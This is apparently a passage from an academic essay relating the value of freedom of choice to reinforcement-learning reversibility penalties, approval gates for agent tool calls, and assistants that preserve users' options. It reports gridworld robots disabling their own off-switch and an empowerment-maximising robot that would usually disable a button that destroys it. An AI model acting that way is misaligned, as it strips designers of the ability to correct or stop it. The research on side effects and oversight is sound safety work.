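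Gustafsson is less troubled by a similar case from the philosopher Giuliano Pontara, in which a person's options are all replaced by a single, slightly better one. He thinks it isn't unreasonable to say that she was better off when she could choose.

Someone who values making real decisions would treat the two cases alike, because she has no real decision to make in either. Gustafsson's reply will convince people who value having options, but people who value deciding could accept the result. Sugden seems to accept part of the result. He writes that the larger menu in a similar case caters better to the range of preferences people might have but offers less scope for significant choice. He adds that significant choices develop valuable faculties, but Gustafsson notes that this would make them valuable as a means.

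In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall gives different reasons to doubt that more options are always better. People sometimes lead their lives on their own terms by closing options off, for example by marrying, and an enticing option can draw someone away from plans she cares about. Gustafsson could accept both points, because they concern how extra options affect the rest of a person's life, while his third condition is only about the terminal value of the freedom itself.

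### Whether one can be freer without any choice

Sen imagines someone who decides to spend Sunday reading *Cymbeline*. In a second scenario, she has to read the memoirs of a matinee idol, which she would never have chosen. In a third, she has to read *Cymbeline*. Sen thinks it would be absurd to call her equally unfree in the last two cases. If he is right, two menus with one option each can differ in freedom, and the fourth condition is false.

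Gustafsson replies that the two cases can't differ in freedom of choice, since neither involves a choice, so Sen must be using "freedom" in a wider sense that includes being able to lead the life one would choose. This seems right for an expected-utility agent too. She already gives a higher utility to reading *Cymbeline* than to reading the memoirs. If she also gave extra utility to the freedom of being made to read *Cymbeline*, she might be counting the same advantage twice.

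### Two meanings of valuable choice

Peter Jones and Sugden published an earlier version of the paradox in 1982. In their example, a prisoner learns that the guards will no longer lock his cell but will shoot him if he leaves it. They assumed that adding an option increases freedom if, and only if, one could reasonably prefer it to everything already on the menu. Adding "stay" to "get shot" therefore increases freedom, but adding "get shot" to "stay" does not. It follows that having to stay offers more freedom than having to get shot, which contradicts the assumption that neither offers any.

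Gustafsson thinks their version is easier to answer. The prisoner is clearly better off if he can stay in his cell, but this may be because he lives rather than because he has more valuable freedom. That reply isn't available in the insurance case, where a rational person could prefer either to buy the insurance or to skip it.

Jones and Sugden suggest that "valuable choice" has two meanings. A menu can be valuable because it can satisfy many reasonable preferences, or because it requires a significant act of choice. They suggest that each condition seems plausible because we switch between these meanings. They don't conclude that freedom of choice lacks terminal value.

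The last two rows of the table show how this might work. The fourth row scores menus by how well they satisfy reasonable preferences. On that score, free insurance alone is better than compulsory insurance at full price, so we have no reason to accept the fourth condition. The third row scores menus by how significant a choice they require. Free insurance makes the decision trivial, so on that score we have no reason to accept the third condition. Each score is consistent on its own.

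Gustafsson answers that we can combine both meanings into one overall value of freedom of choice, which should satisfy his conditions. But a combined score can be consistent. Adding the two rows gives 2.5 for {buy} and 4 for each of the other three menus, which breaks only the fourth condition. Someone who wanted that condition to hold only for acts of choice has no reason to apply it to the sum.

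Gustafsson could still object, with good reason, that the fourth row doesn't measure freedom of choice. It measures how well the buyer can expect to do if she is unsure which preferences she will have, which is the kind of instrumental value in Kreps's formula. Without that row, anyone who wants to maintain that freedom of choice has terminal value has to say either that bad options add freedom or that a good option can take freedom away. Neither claim is contradictory, but both are harder to believe than the general claim that freedom of choice is good in itself.

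### Freedom as a condition for other values

Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty is not in Its Value*, rejects Carter's claim that freedom has value independently of what one is free to do. He thinks that certain actions have value only when someone performs them freely, and that freedom enables them to have this value without adding any of its own.

Generosity might be an example of a good that depends on having options. A man who gives £100 to a hospital may be acting admirably. If the state takes the £100 from him and gives it to the hospital instead, the hospital benefits equally, but he has done nothing generous. He couldn't have been generous without the freedom to keep the money, but we needn't say that this freedom was worth something in addition to his generosity.

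This avoids the paradox, because F is zero for every menu. It also explains why someone who sees buying the insurance as an act of prudence might care whether she could have skipped it. But it gives her no reason to want options that don't affect the value of what she does, such as the employee's lower salaries.

### A measure between two extremes

Fayard and colleagues take a more practical approach to evaluating the lives open to a person, and think both the quality and the variety of those lives should count. Their measure falls between an instrumental extreme, where only the best option matters, and an intrinsic extreme, where freedom comes from having all the equally desirable alternatives available.

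One way to value a set of options is to score each option on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. An option adds nothing if another on the menu is at least as good on every dimension and better on one. For example, being able to hop to work on one leg is worth nothing to someone who can walk there. A function φ then adjusts the value of what is available to reflect how much the person cares about freedom. A convex φ magnifies high values, which moves the measure towards counting only the best option, whereas a concave φ gives relatively more weight to options of lower value.

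Suppose the dimensions for the insurance buyer are safety and money. Free insurance is as safe as buying and costs no more than skipping, so {free} gets the same score as the full menu. It also scores above {buy}, which breaks Gustafsson's fourth condition. A measure of how good a person's opportunities are overall can break this condition without being faulty, but the violation means we can't use the measure to determine how much of a menu's score is terminal value, because φ changes the weight of options whose quality already counts.

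### Two buyers who count

Gustafsson's paradox concerns what is valuable, so it doesn't stop an agent from valuing large menus, whether or not they are good in themselves. Expected utility theory requires the agent to rank gambles consistently. If the agent's outcomes include what was on the menu, it can meet this requirement with a utility function that adds 1 for each option. The agent will violate Gustafsson's second condition, but that condition is a claim about the value of freedom, not a rule of decision theory.

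The shared-trace test can distinguish this agent from one that counts options for instrumental reasons. Suppose two buyers both rank menus by length. The first gets a utility of 1 from each option on the menu and cares about nothing else. The second will want exactly one of the three options, each with probability one third, and gets a utility of 3 if she has it and 0 otherwise. Both value {buy, skip, free} at 3 and {buy} at 1, and their choices between menus would never differ.

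Both buyers believe that the insurance scheme offers all three options. Each can join the scheme or take a cash payment worth 2 to her, and both plan to join. They then learn that buying is the only option in the scheme, and each copies her utilities to the new model by trace.

In the first buyer's old model, every trace in which she joins and buys insurance has a utility of 3, because the scheme had three options. She copies the 3, compares it with the 2 from the cash payment and joins. By her own standards she should have taken the cash, because the scheme now has only one option and is worth 1 to her. Trace-level translation loses something she values terminally, as it did for the vending-machine customer who likes to choose.

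The translation loses nothing in the second buyer's case, as long as her traces record what she wanted, as the diner's traces also had to. She calculates that the scheme now gives her what she wants only a third of the time. Its expected utility is therefore 1, so she takes the cash.

Wall describes a person in the first buyer's position. She thinks she has a range of options, deliberates, and picks the one that seems best. She then learns that it was the only one she ever had. Wall thinks she would judge that her choice had lacked something significant, even though she would have made the same decision and got the same result if the other options had been real. If she had copied her utilities by trace, she would have no such regret, because this would give her choice the value it had when she thought the other options were real.

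Someone who agrees with Pellegrino faces the same problem. If buying insurance is worth 10 to her as a free act of prudence and 4 when compulsory, the trace "bought insurance" has two utilities, depending on whether she could have skipped it. The translation may copy the wrong one even though she assigns no value to freedom itself. The problem arises because her utility function depends on the menu, and philosophers can agree that it does while disagreeing about whether freedom is valuable in itself.

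## A robot that must always be able to return to its start

An engineer can write a utility function that depends on the menu for a machine, so such a function needn't come from a love of freedom. Skalse and Abate consider a robot with the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The robot can follow this instruction without ever going back, as long as it avoids places from which it couldn't return.

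In reinforcement learning, designers usually state a robot's goal as a reward R(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s. The robot tries to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. It isn't obvious how to write the instruction in this form, because the reward depends on the actions the robot takes, while the instruction requires only that it be able to return, whether or not it ever does.

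### Rewards that depend on what is possible

Skalse and Abate therefore define a modal reward, R♦(s, a, τ), whose third argument is the transition function τ. This function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, so it determines which states the robot can reach from any state. In a simple case, the robot gets 1 for reaching a goal and −1 if it ever enters a state from which it can't return to the start.

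Their Theorem 3 has two parts:

- For any modal reward and any one transition function, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way.
- Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward does this for every transition function.

In any one environment, the ordinary reward R(s, a) = R♦(s, a, τ), with that environment's τ, matches the modal reward. The rest of the theorem follows from the definition of "vacuous", which means that one ordinary reward ranks policies correctly for every τ. We therefore still have to check whether the return instruction is vacuous.

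An ordinary reward can't express the requirement that a robot always be able to return to its start. Suppose the robot can stay at the start or go down to a cellar and stay there, and the goal is somewhere else. If the cellar has stairs, both plans score 0. If the robot can get in but not out, going down scores −1, so staying at the start is better. Each plan involves the same states and actions in both cases, so an ordinary reward gives it the same total with or without the stairs, and can't rank the plans equally in one case and unequally in the other.

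A reward that is right for one environment may be enough for a robot that works only there, but Skalse and Abate argue that to write it, the designer would have to list by hand every state from which the robot can return to its start. This takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and much of the point of reinforcement learning is to do without it. They also want goals that still work when a simulator is inaccurate. If a simulation understates the risks, a robot trained to keep well away from danger should be safer in the real world than one trained only to avoid the danger itself.

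In their appendix, Skalse and Abate sketch a method by which a robot could learn the way back while it learns its task. Let V(s′) be the most the robot could collect from its next state s′ if its only reward were 1 for entering the start. The robot then receives

R(s, a, s′) × tanh V(s′)

where tanh squeezes V into the range from 0 to 1. It earns nothing for moving to a state from which it can't return. This works only if the task's rewards are positive. If every step costs 1, the robot does better by getting stuck, because multiplying by 0 cancels the cost.

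### The instruction in temporal logic

In computation tree logic, which describes branching structure, the return instruction is AG EF start. A means "on every path", G means "at every point", E means "on some path" and F means "at some point". The formula means that from every point on every path, some continuation reaches the start.

AG should cover only the paths the robot's policy might produce, while EF can cover any path the robot is able to take. If AG covered every possible path, a robot in a building with one trapdoor would break the instruction even if it never went near the trapdoor.

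Linear temporal logic has the operators G (always) and F (eventually) but not E (on some path). Each formula is true or false of a single path, and a model satisfies a formula if all the model's paths do. Tripakis (2019), in *Temporal logic, CTL*, lists being able to return to the initial state among the properties that aren't linear, because one path doesn't determine whether it holds. For example, a robot that stays in the kitchen forever follows the same path whether the kitchen door is open or locked, so the path doesn't show whether the robot could return to its start.

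The computer scientist Mike Gordon has a short proof that linear temporal logic can't express "can always reach a state where P is true". The proof uses two models, which we can picture as a robot in a hall. In the dock model, the robot can wait in the hall or move to a charging dock and stay there. In the hall-only model, it can only wait.

The hall-only model has a single path, on which the robot waits forever, and the dock model contains that path too. So any linear formula true on every path of the dock model is also true of the hall-only model. But the robot can always reach the dock in the dock model and never in the hall-only model, so no linear formula can express that the robot can always reach the dock.

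### Two rooms with silent locks

A utility function can give each trace any number, rather than only sorting paths into good and bad as a linear formula does, but this finer scale doesn't help.

Suppose a robot can enter a room on its left or a room on its right. In the left-safe model, the left door never locks behind it and the right door locks half the time. The right-safe model reverses the doors' behavior. The locks are silent and invisible, so locking a door only removes a possible next step. The two models have the same traces, because in both the robot can stay in either room and can sometimes come back out of either one.

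The robot is choosing between two plans, and under both it enters a room and stays there:

| Plan | Chance of a way back, left-safe model | Chance of a way back, right-safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the left room and stay | 1 | ½ |
| Enter the right room and stay | ½ | 1 |

A robot that follows the return instruction should go left in the left-safe model and right in the right-safe model. Let u(left) and u(right) be the utilities of the traces that the two plans produce. Each plan is certain to produce the same trace in both models, so its expected utility is the utility of that trace. Following the instruction in both models would therefore require both u(left) > u(right) and u(right) > u(left), which no utility function on traces can satisfy.

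No single u suits both models, whether it adds up rewards step by step or judges the whole course of events at once, although each model taken alone has a suitable u, as in Theorem 3. So by the shared-trace test, this robot's goal depends on something that isn't in the traces. A robot could soon tell the models apart by trying the doors, but neither plan includes trying a door.

A utility function over trajectories could handle the two rooms by penalising the state "locked in", because trajectories list states. It would still fail in the cellar, where the state is just "in the cellar" and only the transition function shows whether there are stairs.

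### Penalties for losing the way back

Well before Skalse and Abate defined modal rewards, researchers were building reversibility into agents to prevent side effects, meaning damage that a robot does on the way to its goal because its reward function doesn't penalize that damage. For example, a robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase in its path.

The simplest rule forbids the robot to make the start unreachable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that a robot with this rule could never make an omelette, however much we wanted one, because it can't unbreak the eggs. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

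r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here d measures how far the new state s′ departs from a baseline state b, and β sets how much this matters. To define d, they first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

reach(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the robot takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over policies. If γ is 1, reach(x; y) is the robot's best chance of ever getting from x to y. With the start as the baseline, d = 1 − reach(s′; start) turns the return instruction into a penalty.

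Once the robot can't return to its start, this penalty is 1 regardless of the damage, whether the robot has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a box blocks the robot's way. If the robot pushes the box sideways, it can push it back later, but it will then be standing on the other side of the box. Because it can't return to the exact starting state, it gets the same full penalty as for pushing the box into a corner permanently. In the test, the robot took the shorter route, which pushed the box into the corner.

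Relative reachability, their alternative, averages over all n states of the world:

d(s; b) = (1/n) · Σ max(reach(b; y) − reach(s; y), 0), summed over every state y

Suppose there are 100 states and γ is 1. If pushing the box into the corner puts 40 states out of reach, the penalty is 0.40, compared with 0.05 if pushing it sideways puts 5 out of reach. The robot now has a reason to push the box sideways, and it did so in the test.

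The baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues found a different kind of misbehaviour in each of three gridworlds:

| Gridworld | What the robot did | Penalty that led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Took a dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it | Relative reachability, compared with the starting state |
| Vase | Rescued a vase from the belt for a reward, then put it back to break | Discounted relative reachability, compared with a world where the robot had never acted |
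| Box | Pushed the box into a corner | Reachability of the baseline state alone, whichever baseline they used |

Relative reachability avoided all three when the baseline was what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action.

The plain return penalty did no harm in the sushi restaurant only because it had no influence on the robot. The belt keeps moving, so the exact starting state was unreachable whatever the robot did, and the penalty was always 1. A designer who wants the return instruction to have any effect in a changing world has to say which features of the start the robot must be able to restore.

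### From states to goals and future tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what a robot can achieve instead of which states it can reach. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the robot could collect of reward Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The robot's reward is then

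R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The numerator is the total change in the robot's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. The denominator puts this on a scale that doesn't depend on the size of the auxiliary rewards.

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random. They reasoned that spilt paint interferes with many goals, so a robot that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. They tested their method in five gridworlds, each with one thing the robot should avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet. A robot with an accurate model and this reward passed all five tests. The version of relative reachability they used failed the off-switch and vase tests. A model-free version of their own method also disabled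 the off-switch.

The method worked with surprisingly few random rewards. Five were enough, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later got good results in larger environments with only one.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar term from the idea that we may want the robot to do something else afterwards. The robot gets an extra reward in each state s:

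β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps the robot would need to reach that task's goal. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. If returning to the start is the only possible future task, the return instruction takes the form of a reward. The sum has the same form as Kreps's formula for the diner, with tasks replacing taste states, and so resembles the power measure.

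In the gridworlds, this reward gave the robot a reason to take the sushi, because a future task might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the robot only for tasks that would still have been possible if it had done nothing. In a world without chance, they replace Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(b), where b is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, Vᵢ(b) is 0 for any task that needs it, so the robot gains nothing by taking it.

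They also changed their minds about the baseline. Suppose the robot has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the robot is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so a robot that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment has no reason to close the door. It does have a reason if the baseline is a world in which it never left the house, so the 2020 paper recommends that baseline.

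### Reversible tool calls

By 2026, much of this work concerned AI agents that operate software through tool calls, which are commands to other programs such as "delete this file" or "issue a refund". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0 to R4, according to what the agent could restore or compensate for afterwards. By default, a gate requires approval before any call in classes R2 to R4. By design, the classes don't reflect how bad the effect would be, so a separate check has to cover that. The box experiment is a good reason to have that check.

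*POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of calls that would undo what the agent has done, and scores each step of the way back. An exact inverse gets full marks. A call that only compensates for the action loses marks in proportion to what it fails to recover, so a refund that returns 90% of the money might score 0.9. Using something up irreversibly scores 0.

A robot can also learn reversibility from the order in which things happen, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which refers to a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues. But order alone could mislead the robot in the two-room example. If it always stayed in whichever room it entered, its records would show both rooms only after the start, whether the doors were locked or it had never tried to leave.

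*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) applies a modal condition to a whole group of agents. The group counts as reversible as long as its supervisor has at least one authorised intervention J that satisfies

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

For a delivery company, the risk might be the worst-case chance that a van still enters a closed region after the intervention, and the service might be deliveries to other regions. The supervisor, not the agents, has the option to intervene, and the condition can hold even if nobody does.

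### Who values the way back

That last definition makes explicit that designers want reversibility for their own reasons, which the earlier penalties leave implicit. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game, in which the designers state a reward, the robot acts on it, and the designers correct the reward when they see what went wrong. If a factory robot smashes expensive equipment in an early round, correcting the reward won't restore it. Reversibility is instrumentally valuable to the designers because the stated reward may be wrong. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as how wrong the designers think the reward might be.

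The robot receives only a reward with the penalty already subtracted, not this reason, and it maximises the total. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, after which the robot can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty fraction is therefore 1, and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, the robot finishes its task for a net reward of 0.33. When λ is above 1, it never finishes the task, so that it can keep abilities it has no plans to use, as we would expect of an agent that valued those abilities terminally.

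So being able to return has instrumental value for the designers and terminal value for the robot, at least if the robot really maximises this number. The planning agents in the experiments do, but a network trained on the same reward might not. Turner's blog post *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which shares the paper's title, warns that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. Rewards change a network during training, but what it ends up valuing has to be established separately.

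Choosing λ is also harder than this reading suggests. Overman and Bayati (2026) object in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, doesn't guarantee how often things will go wrong, and requires the optimal values for every auxiliary reward.

A robot with no penalty for losing the way back may still avoid a one-way door if it expects more work. In this example, the door would save it 1 unit of effort on its current job, but there is a 20% chance that someone will then offer it a job worth 10 back at the start. Without a way back, it would lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, which is more than the door saves, so it takes the long way round. A robot with no expectations about future jobs and a penalty of 2 for losing the way back makes the same choice.

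Suppose both robots are told that the building will be demolished as soon as they finish, with nobody inside and nothing worth saving. The robot that expected more work now goes through the one-way door and saves 1, while the robot with the penalty still goes the long way round. Its designers would presumably switch the penalty off if they were watching, because they have no further use for the way back either.

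A robot that really expected someone to ask for the sushi would have a good instrumental reason to take it from the customer, so making a robot expect future tasks may not be the best way to give it the designers' values. Krakovna and colleagues compare the robot's options with a baseline, which removes part of the instrumental value those options would have for such a robot.

Turner and colleagues' method is even less like valuing options, because it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that has been switched off. A penalty for losses would give it no reason to leave the switch alone, and the version of the method that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test. An agent that valued options, whether terminally or instrumentally, would welcome the gain in ability. The designers want to prevent that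 gain, because the option they care about is their own, to correct the robot.

### Where the instruction falls on a map of goals

Ordinary rewards can't express the return instruction, or some other goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some rankings of behaviours, and some rankings of trajectories, don't correspond to any ordinary reward. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal. One way is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Three of the differences in expressivity help to show where the return instruction fits among these 17.

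Utility functions over trajectories can express tasks that ordinary rewards cannot. A simple example from Skalse and Abate's appendix is "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both best under an ordinary reward, then so is any mixture of the two, such as zigzagging. A utility function over trajectories can assign 1 only to straight routes, because its value depends on the whole route.

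Utility functions over trajectories can't express some goals either. Subramani and colleagues give the example of making a certain course of events at least 50% likely, without caring whether it is any likelier. An instruction to keep a way back with a probability of at least 90% would be similar, because a utility function that favoured trajectories with a way back would always rank 95% above 90%. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of gambles over them that no utility function can reproduce must break one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. An expected-utility agent therefore can't have such a goal.

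Functions that assign a number directly to each policy can distinguish two robots that behave identically everywhere they go but would act differently in a place they never visit. That difference lies in how the robots would act, whereas the return instruction concerns what a robot is able to do.

This map puts a goal about unused possibilities at the level of ordinary rewards, though such a goal may seem to belong near the top. Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms one environment at a time and allow a new objective for each environment, so by the first part of Theorem 3, an ordinary reward can always match the return instruction. The difficulty appears only if the same objective must work in every environment, which they never require.

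Unlike the threshold goals, the return instruction doesn't break any axiom. Within any one model, an agent can follow it by maximising expected utility, but problems arise when the model changes.

### Carrying the instruction to a new model

Suppose the robot believes the left-safe model. Working in the left room is worth 5 to it, working in the right room is worth 8, and having a way back is worth another 10, even if the robot never uses it. The left room is therefore worth 15. The right room is worth 18 if the door stays open and 8 if it locks, or 13 on average, so the robot plans to go left.

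It then learns that the right-safe model is true and translates its goal by trace. The trace "entered the left room, stayed" had a utility of 15. The trace "entered the right room, stayed" had two utilities, which the robot averages to 13. It therefore still goes left, although by its own standards the left room is now worth only 5 + ½ × 10 = 10 and the right room is worth 18.

A robot that instrumentally values being able to return makes the same plan in the old model but not in the new one. Suppose someone is certain to call it back for a job worth 10. Its traces record whether it got back and did the job, so "left room, called, returned" is worth 15 and "left room, called, couldn't leave" is worth 5. The robot copies these utilities, uses the right-safe model to calculate that the left room is worth 10 and the right room 18, and goes right.

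Matching states instead of traces would not preserve the terminal value. If the robot copied the reward of the state "in the cellar" from a model with stairs to a model without them, it would still go down. Instead, it should carry over R♦ itself, the rule that takes a transition function as an argument, and recalculate the rewards with the new τ. Labelling each state with what is reachable from it has the same effect only if the labels are also recalculated. The robot needs to know which state in the new model counts as the start, but it doesn't need to match the new traces to old ones.

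A designer who moves a robot to a new building should likewise keep the formula for the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty and recompute the penalty from the new floor plan. Penalties computed for the old building would protect exits that may not exist in the new one.

Trace-level translation therefore loses something the robot values terminally, but it preserves the designers' goal. They wanted the robot to be able to return only in case they had to correct it, and they can see from the right-safe model that it should go right. If they notice the mistake after the robot has gone left, it has a 50% chance of already being locked in.

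## An assistant that leaves the choice to someone else

An assistant often has to decide what to do with options that belong to the person it serves. Suppose it can book a traveller on one of two trains or ask her which she wants. It assigns probability p to her preferring the first train. Booking the train she prefers is worth 1 and booking the other is worth 0. If the assistant asks, she will pick the one she prefers.

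If the assistant books without asking, it should book the train the traveller more likely prefers, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Leaving the choice open is therefore worth 1 − max(p, 1 − p). This is the umbrella calculation again, with her preference in place of the weather. A second assistant adds a fixed 0.1 for her autonomy whenever she has both trains to choose from and chooses herself.

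| p | Booking the likelier train | Gain from leaving the choice open | Gain with 0.1 for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first assistant gains nothing from asking when it is certain, but the second always gains at least 0.1. We can therefore test whether an assistant values autonomy terminally by checking whether it still leaves the choice open when it is sure of the answer. Asking must have some drawback, or an assistant that gains nothing from it would be indifferent and might ask anyway. If the traveller's time and trouble in answering reduce the gain by 0.05, the first assistant asks when p is 0.6 or 0.9 and books when p is 0.99, while the second always asks.

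### Other reasons to ask when sure

Sher's *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (2015) gives a political version of the test. Suppose everyone knows that Ann would never criticise the government, because she thinks she should be loyal to it whatever it does. Being free to criticise it has no instrumental value for her, yet many people would object if the government took that freedom away. Sher uses "option value" only for the instrumental value of a menu, and calls the value of access in itself "access value". He proves that, under certain conditions, an overall measure that depends only on these two values must be a weighted average of them.

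Sher also points out that this combined measure would suit an imaginary person who valued flexibility only because she was unsure of her tastes. The identification problem therefore applies to assistants too. An assistant that is certain and adds 0.1 for autonomy gains as much from asking as one with p = 0.9 that adds nothing, so we have to know what an assistant believes before we can use the test.

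An assistant that is sure which train its user wants might also ask her because she enjoys choosing. Some of the people who paid to choose between equally good lotteries may have enjoyed it too. The assistant might also want to avoid blame, or to learn about her for later trips. To rule out these reasons, we could tell it that she will be equally content whether or not it asks, that nobody will check, and that it will never serve her again.

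*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes a related test for language models. A user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. In early trials, models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added arguments for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. The researchers prefer that models leave the decision to the user, partly because people shouldn't rely on current models for such decisions after a single exchange. That reason would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. Their other reason is that users become less the source of their own actions when a model decides for them, which could still matter if the model were certain to be right.

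*Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often assistants made value-laden choices for users. With neutral notes in memory, assistants did so in at most 3% of answers. A preference planted in memory raised the rate to 95% for DeepSeek, 80% for Gemini and 38% for GLM, while Luna and Haiku stayed at 5% or below. We would expect such a rise if the first three leave choices open only because they don't know what the user wants. But they may instead have read the stored preference as permission to decide, and an assistant that valued autonomy could also act on that permission.

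### When the assistant thinks the traveller is wrong

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for her own good. Suppose asking is free, but the traveller has a 5% chance of misreading the timetable and picking the wrong train. An assistant that is sure which train is right gets 1 by booking and 0.95 by asking, so an assistant that values her options only instrumentally now has a reason to take the choice away. The assistant that values autonomy terminally gets 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 by asking, and still asks. If her chance of a mistake were 20%, it would get only 0.9 by asking, and would book too. It can therefore still be paternalistic, but in this example only when her chance of picking the wrong train is more than 10%.

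An assistant can also give autonomy too much weight. It may make the traveller choose even when she is tired and would rather it just booked for her. Sher accepts that a measure with access value can conflict with the Pareto criterion, which favours any change that everyone prefers.

The two may also disagree about which train is right. Boot and Thakor (2002), in *The Economic Value of Flexibility When There Is Disagreement*, analyse decision-makers who share the goals and information of the people who could block them, but interpret that information differently. Being able to overrule the others is worthless to a decision-maker when they agree and becomes more valuable as disagreement becomes more likely. This is true even if the decision-maker does not enjoy being in control.

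Suppose only one of the trains will make the traveller's connection. She is 80% sure it is the first, and the assistant is 90% sure it is the second. Letting her choose raises her chance of making the connection from 20% to 80% by her estimate, but lowers it from 90% to 10% by the assistant's. She therefore has a good instrumental reason to insist on choosing, and the assistant has one to refuse. An autonomy term of 0.1 would not make the assistant defer, because the term would have to exceed 0.8. An assistant without such a term should defer only if it takes her disagreement as evidence that it has made a mistake.

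### Rewarding an assistant for what a person could do

Several research groups have made a person's options the assistant's own objective. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) adds a multiple of the person's "empowerment" to the assistant's reward. Empowerment is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states she could reach, so a choice between two trains gives her one bit in base 2.

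In one test, blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. One assistant inferred her goal from her movements. When it had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, she always reached her goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When it treated every square as a possible goal, she succeeded only half the time, because the assistant sometimes put a block on her goal. With the empowerment assistant, she always succeeded but took 4.8 steps on average.

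Du and colleagues also had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an assistant that used an easier-to-compute substitute for empowerment. The assistant raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. When the researchers gave the substitute too much weight, the assistant kept the craft hovering, which prevented the pilot from landing.

They defend empowerment mainly as a stand-in for unknown goals, and say that inferring the goal works better when it can be done accurately. But they also say their method preserves people's autonomy. They describe a robot that knows someone wants to get down a blocked hallway, and could either clear a path or carry her. Here the robot is certain of the goal, and they say only that the better solution depends on the context.

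Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of states. If C(g) is the probability that a person would achieve goal g if she had it, her power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all her possible goals

They set ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0.

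They tested this in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way without ever estimating where she wanted to go. They argue that human goals change and can't be identified reliably, which makes power a stand-in for those goals. But they also call power essential for wellbeing and cite moral arguments for a duty to empower others, so they seem to think it is worth promoting even when goals are known.

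Their robot wouldn't offer as many options as possible, because people make more mistakes with long menus. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone, but it would usually leave a pause button working. An assistant that maximises someone's power can therefore take away a particular option she wants.

### Rewarding an assistant for what a person is likely to do

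In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to give another agent, the leader, more choice. They tried three measures of choice: the number of states the leader could reach within n steps, how evenly its likely future states were spread, and how unpredictable its next move was. They defend giving the leader more choice only as a proxy for helping it achieve its goals, since being able to reach many states helps with most goals.

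Maximising the leader's choice doesn't help with every goal. In one grid, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some helpers that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have had few moves inside. Helpers that looked further ahead and gave later choices enough weight stayed out of the way. In a game of tag, helpers that maximised the leader's choice protected it better than helpers that received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the choice measure gave feedback constantly, not only when someone caught the leader. So designers may use options as a training signal even when they know the goal.

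Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use "effective empowerment", the information a person's actions carry about future states given how she actually behaves. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, it puts a lower bound on her average reward:

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. The proof assumes that she could eventually reach any state and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The method was tested with simulated people in a block-moving grid and a cooking game. In one cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the method's assistant and 69 with one that acted at random.

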